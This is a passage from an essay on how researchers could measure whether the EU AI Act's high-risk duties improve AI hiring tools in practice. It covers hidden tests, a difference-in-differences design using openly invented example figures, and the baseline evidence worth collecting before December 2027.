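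Researchers would also need access. They can test some hiring tools by submitting applications as an employer would, but a vendor's terms may forbid it. Lewis and colleagues suggest adapting the system of accredited researchers in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, so that outsiders could work on auditing methods with AI providers. Authorities already have the power to get the data and could commission the tests themselves.

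*The Bathtub of European AI Governance* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) proposes another source of comparable results: "technical sandboxes", or test environments that measure properties such as accuracy, robustness and bias consistently and repeatably. Providers could use them to assess themselves, notified bodies could use them for outside assessments, and authorities could use them in regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out AI under official supervision. According to the European Parliament's briefing, each member state should have at least one regulatory sandbox running by August 2027.

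If all providers ran the same tests, researchers could compare hundreds of systems without asking each company for access. But providers would know the tests in advance and could adjust their systems to pass. Authorities would therefore have to keep some test cases secret and change them regularly. They would also have to repeat a sample of the providers' tests. Similar back-checks in Gujarat exposed false pollution readings.

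### Using the gap between the two start dates

Between 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, the high-risk duties will apply to new hiring tools but not, for example, to new AI in medical devices. Researchers could measure both groups before and after the first date and compare the changes. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes any trend that affects both groups equally, such as a general improvement in AI.

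With invented figures, the results might look like this:

| | Before December 2027 | Mid-2028 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annex III systems with a complete file | 40% | 90% | +50 points |
| Product AI with a complete file | 50% | 60% | +10 points |
| Annex III systems that fail a hidden test | 30% | 28% | −2 points |
| Product AI that fails a hidden test | 20% | 18% | −2 points |

In this example, the share of systems with complete files rose by 40 points more among the Annex III systems, but the failure rate fell equally in both groups. The duties produced more documents but no extra safety, which would be symbolic compliance. It would not yet be legal endogeneity, because no authority would have accepted the documents as proof of compliance. If the failure rate had fallen by ten points more among the Annex III systems, that would be good evidence of substantive compliance.

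The main flaw is that little may change on 2 December 2027, because most hiring tools on sale in early 2028 could still be exempt as older systems. The European Union's amending regulation exempts even new units if the company had lawfully sold one unit of the same type and model before 2 December 2027. Companies also have a reason to launch products before then. Yew and colleagues cite an estimate that compliance could add up to 17% to the cost of developing an affected system.

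Researchers could limit the study to new systems, but few may appear in eight months, and this design needs more of them than a simple comparison would. If they tested different systems at each date, they would need about 590 per group each time to detect a ten-point difference between the two groups' changes, with failure rates around 25%.

The groups are also hard to compare. No single test suits both a CV sorter and a medical device, and many products with AI already undergo outside checks under older laws. Companies know both dates and may prepare long before either, which would hide part of the effect. Researchers would have to exclude machinery from the product group because it now has separate rules.

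Older, exempt hiring tools might be a better comparison for new hiring tools than medical devices, because the same test can be used on both old and new hiring tools. But newer software may be fairer just because developers have learned more. Companies also choose whether to redesign an old tool or leave it unchanged to keep its exemption, so the tools that remain exempt will not be typical of older ones.

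### What to collect before December 2027

All three designs work better with measurements from before the duties begin. The American court study had few opinions from the 1970s, which makes it hard to tell how much judges changed. Researchers studying the AI Act still have a year to avoid that problem. They could start with the following:

- Hidden-test results for hiring tools now on sale, with the date, the version and the full set of test applications, so that somebody can repeat the test later.
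- A list of Annex III systems on the market. Exempt older systems will not have to appear in the EU database, so without a list nobody will know how many there were.
- Dated copies of consultants' guides, vendors' templates and advertisements. Web archives preserve some public pages but usually miss documents that a vendor sends only to customers.
- Each draft standard that CEN and CENELEC put out for public enquiry, for comparison with the final text.
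- A survey of compliance staff about their budgets, their objections to releases and what managers did in response.
- The number of people in each national authority who can test an AI system. Member states' next reports on their authorities' resources are due in August 2027, and researchers could ask for copies.

Researchers should collect the test results first, because they are the hardest evidence to replace. Once a vendor has overwritten its software, nobody can test the old version. A compliance officer can still be interviewed in 2029 about what happened in 2026, although memories fade and people tend to describe their own part too favorably.

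Companies can help produce this evidence. In 2026, legislators added a provision that lets providers use sensitive personal data, such as applicants' ethnicity, to detect and correct bias when no other data will do. It has strict safeguards and applies before the high-risk duties do. A company that tests its software now and keeps the results could later show that its compliance work had made a difference, which would be more useful to an honest provider than a certificate.

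A baseline from 2027 could understate the Act's effects, good and bad, because companies have been preparing since 2024 and some may already have bought their templates or fixed their worst problems. Researchers should ask companies when they started preparing and compare early starters with late ones.

The Commission's evaluations will not make up for a missing baseline. The first is due by 2 August 2028, eight months after the Annex III duties start to apply and the same day the product duties do. In it, the Commission must pay specific attention to authorities' resources, penalties, the standards adopted, and how many companies have entered the market. None of these measures how AI systems treat people, although the Commission must consider effects on health, safety and fundamental rights when it proposes amendments. A public report on the whole Act is due by August 2029, and an assessment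 of its enforcement by August 2031.

By then, most of the hiring software now on sale will have changed many times. Vendors often run it on their own servers and update it without telling applicants or researchers. If our company replaces its ranking model in January 2028, outsiders won't be able to find out how the version it sold in November 2027 treated a 58-year-old applicant unless somebody tested it at the time.
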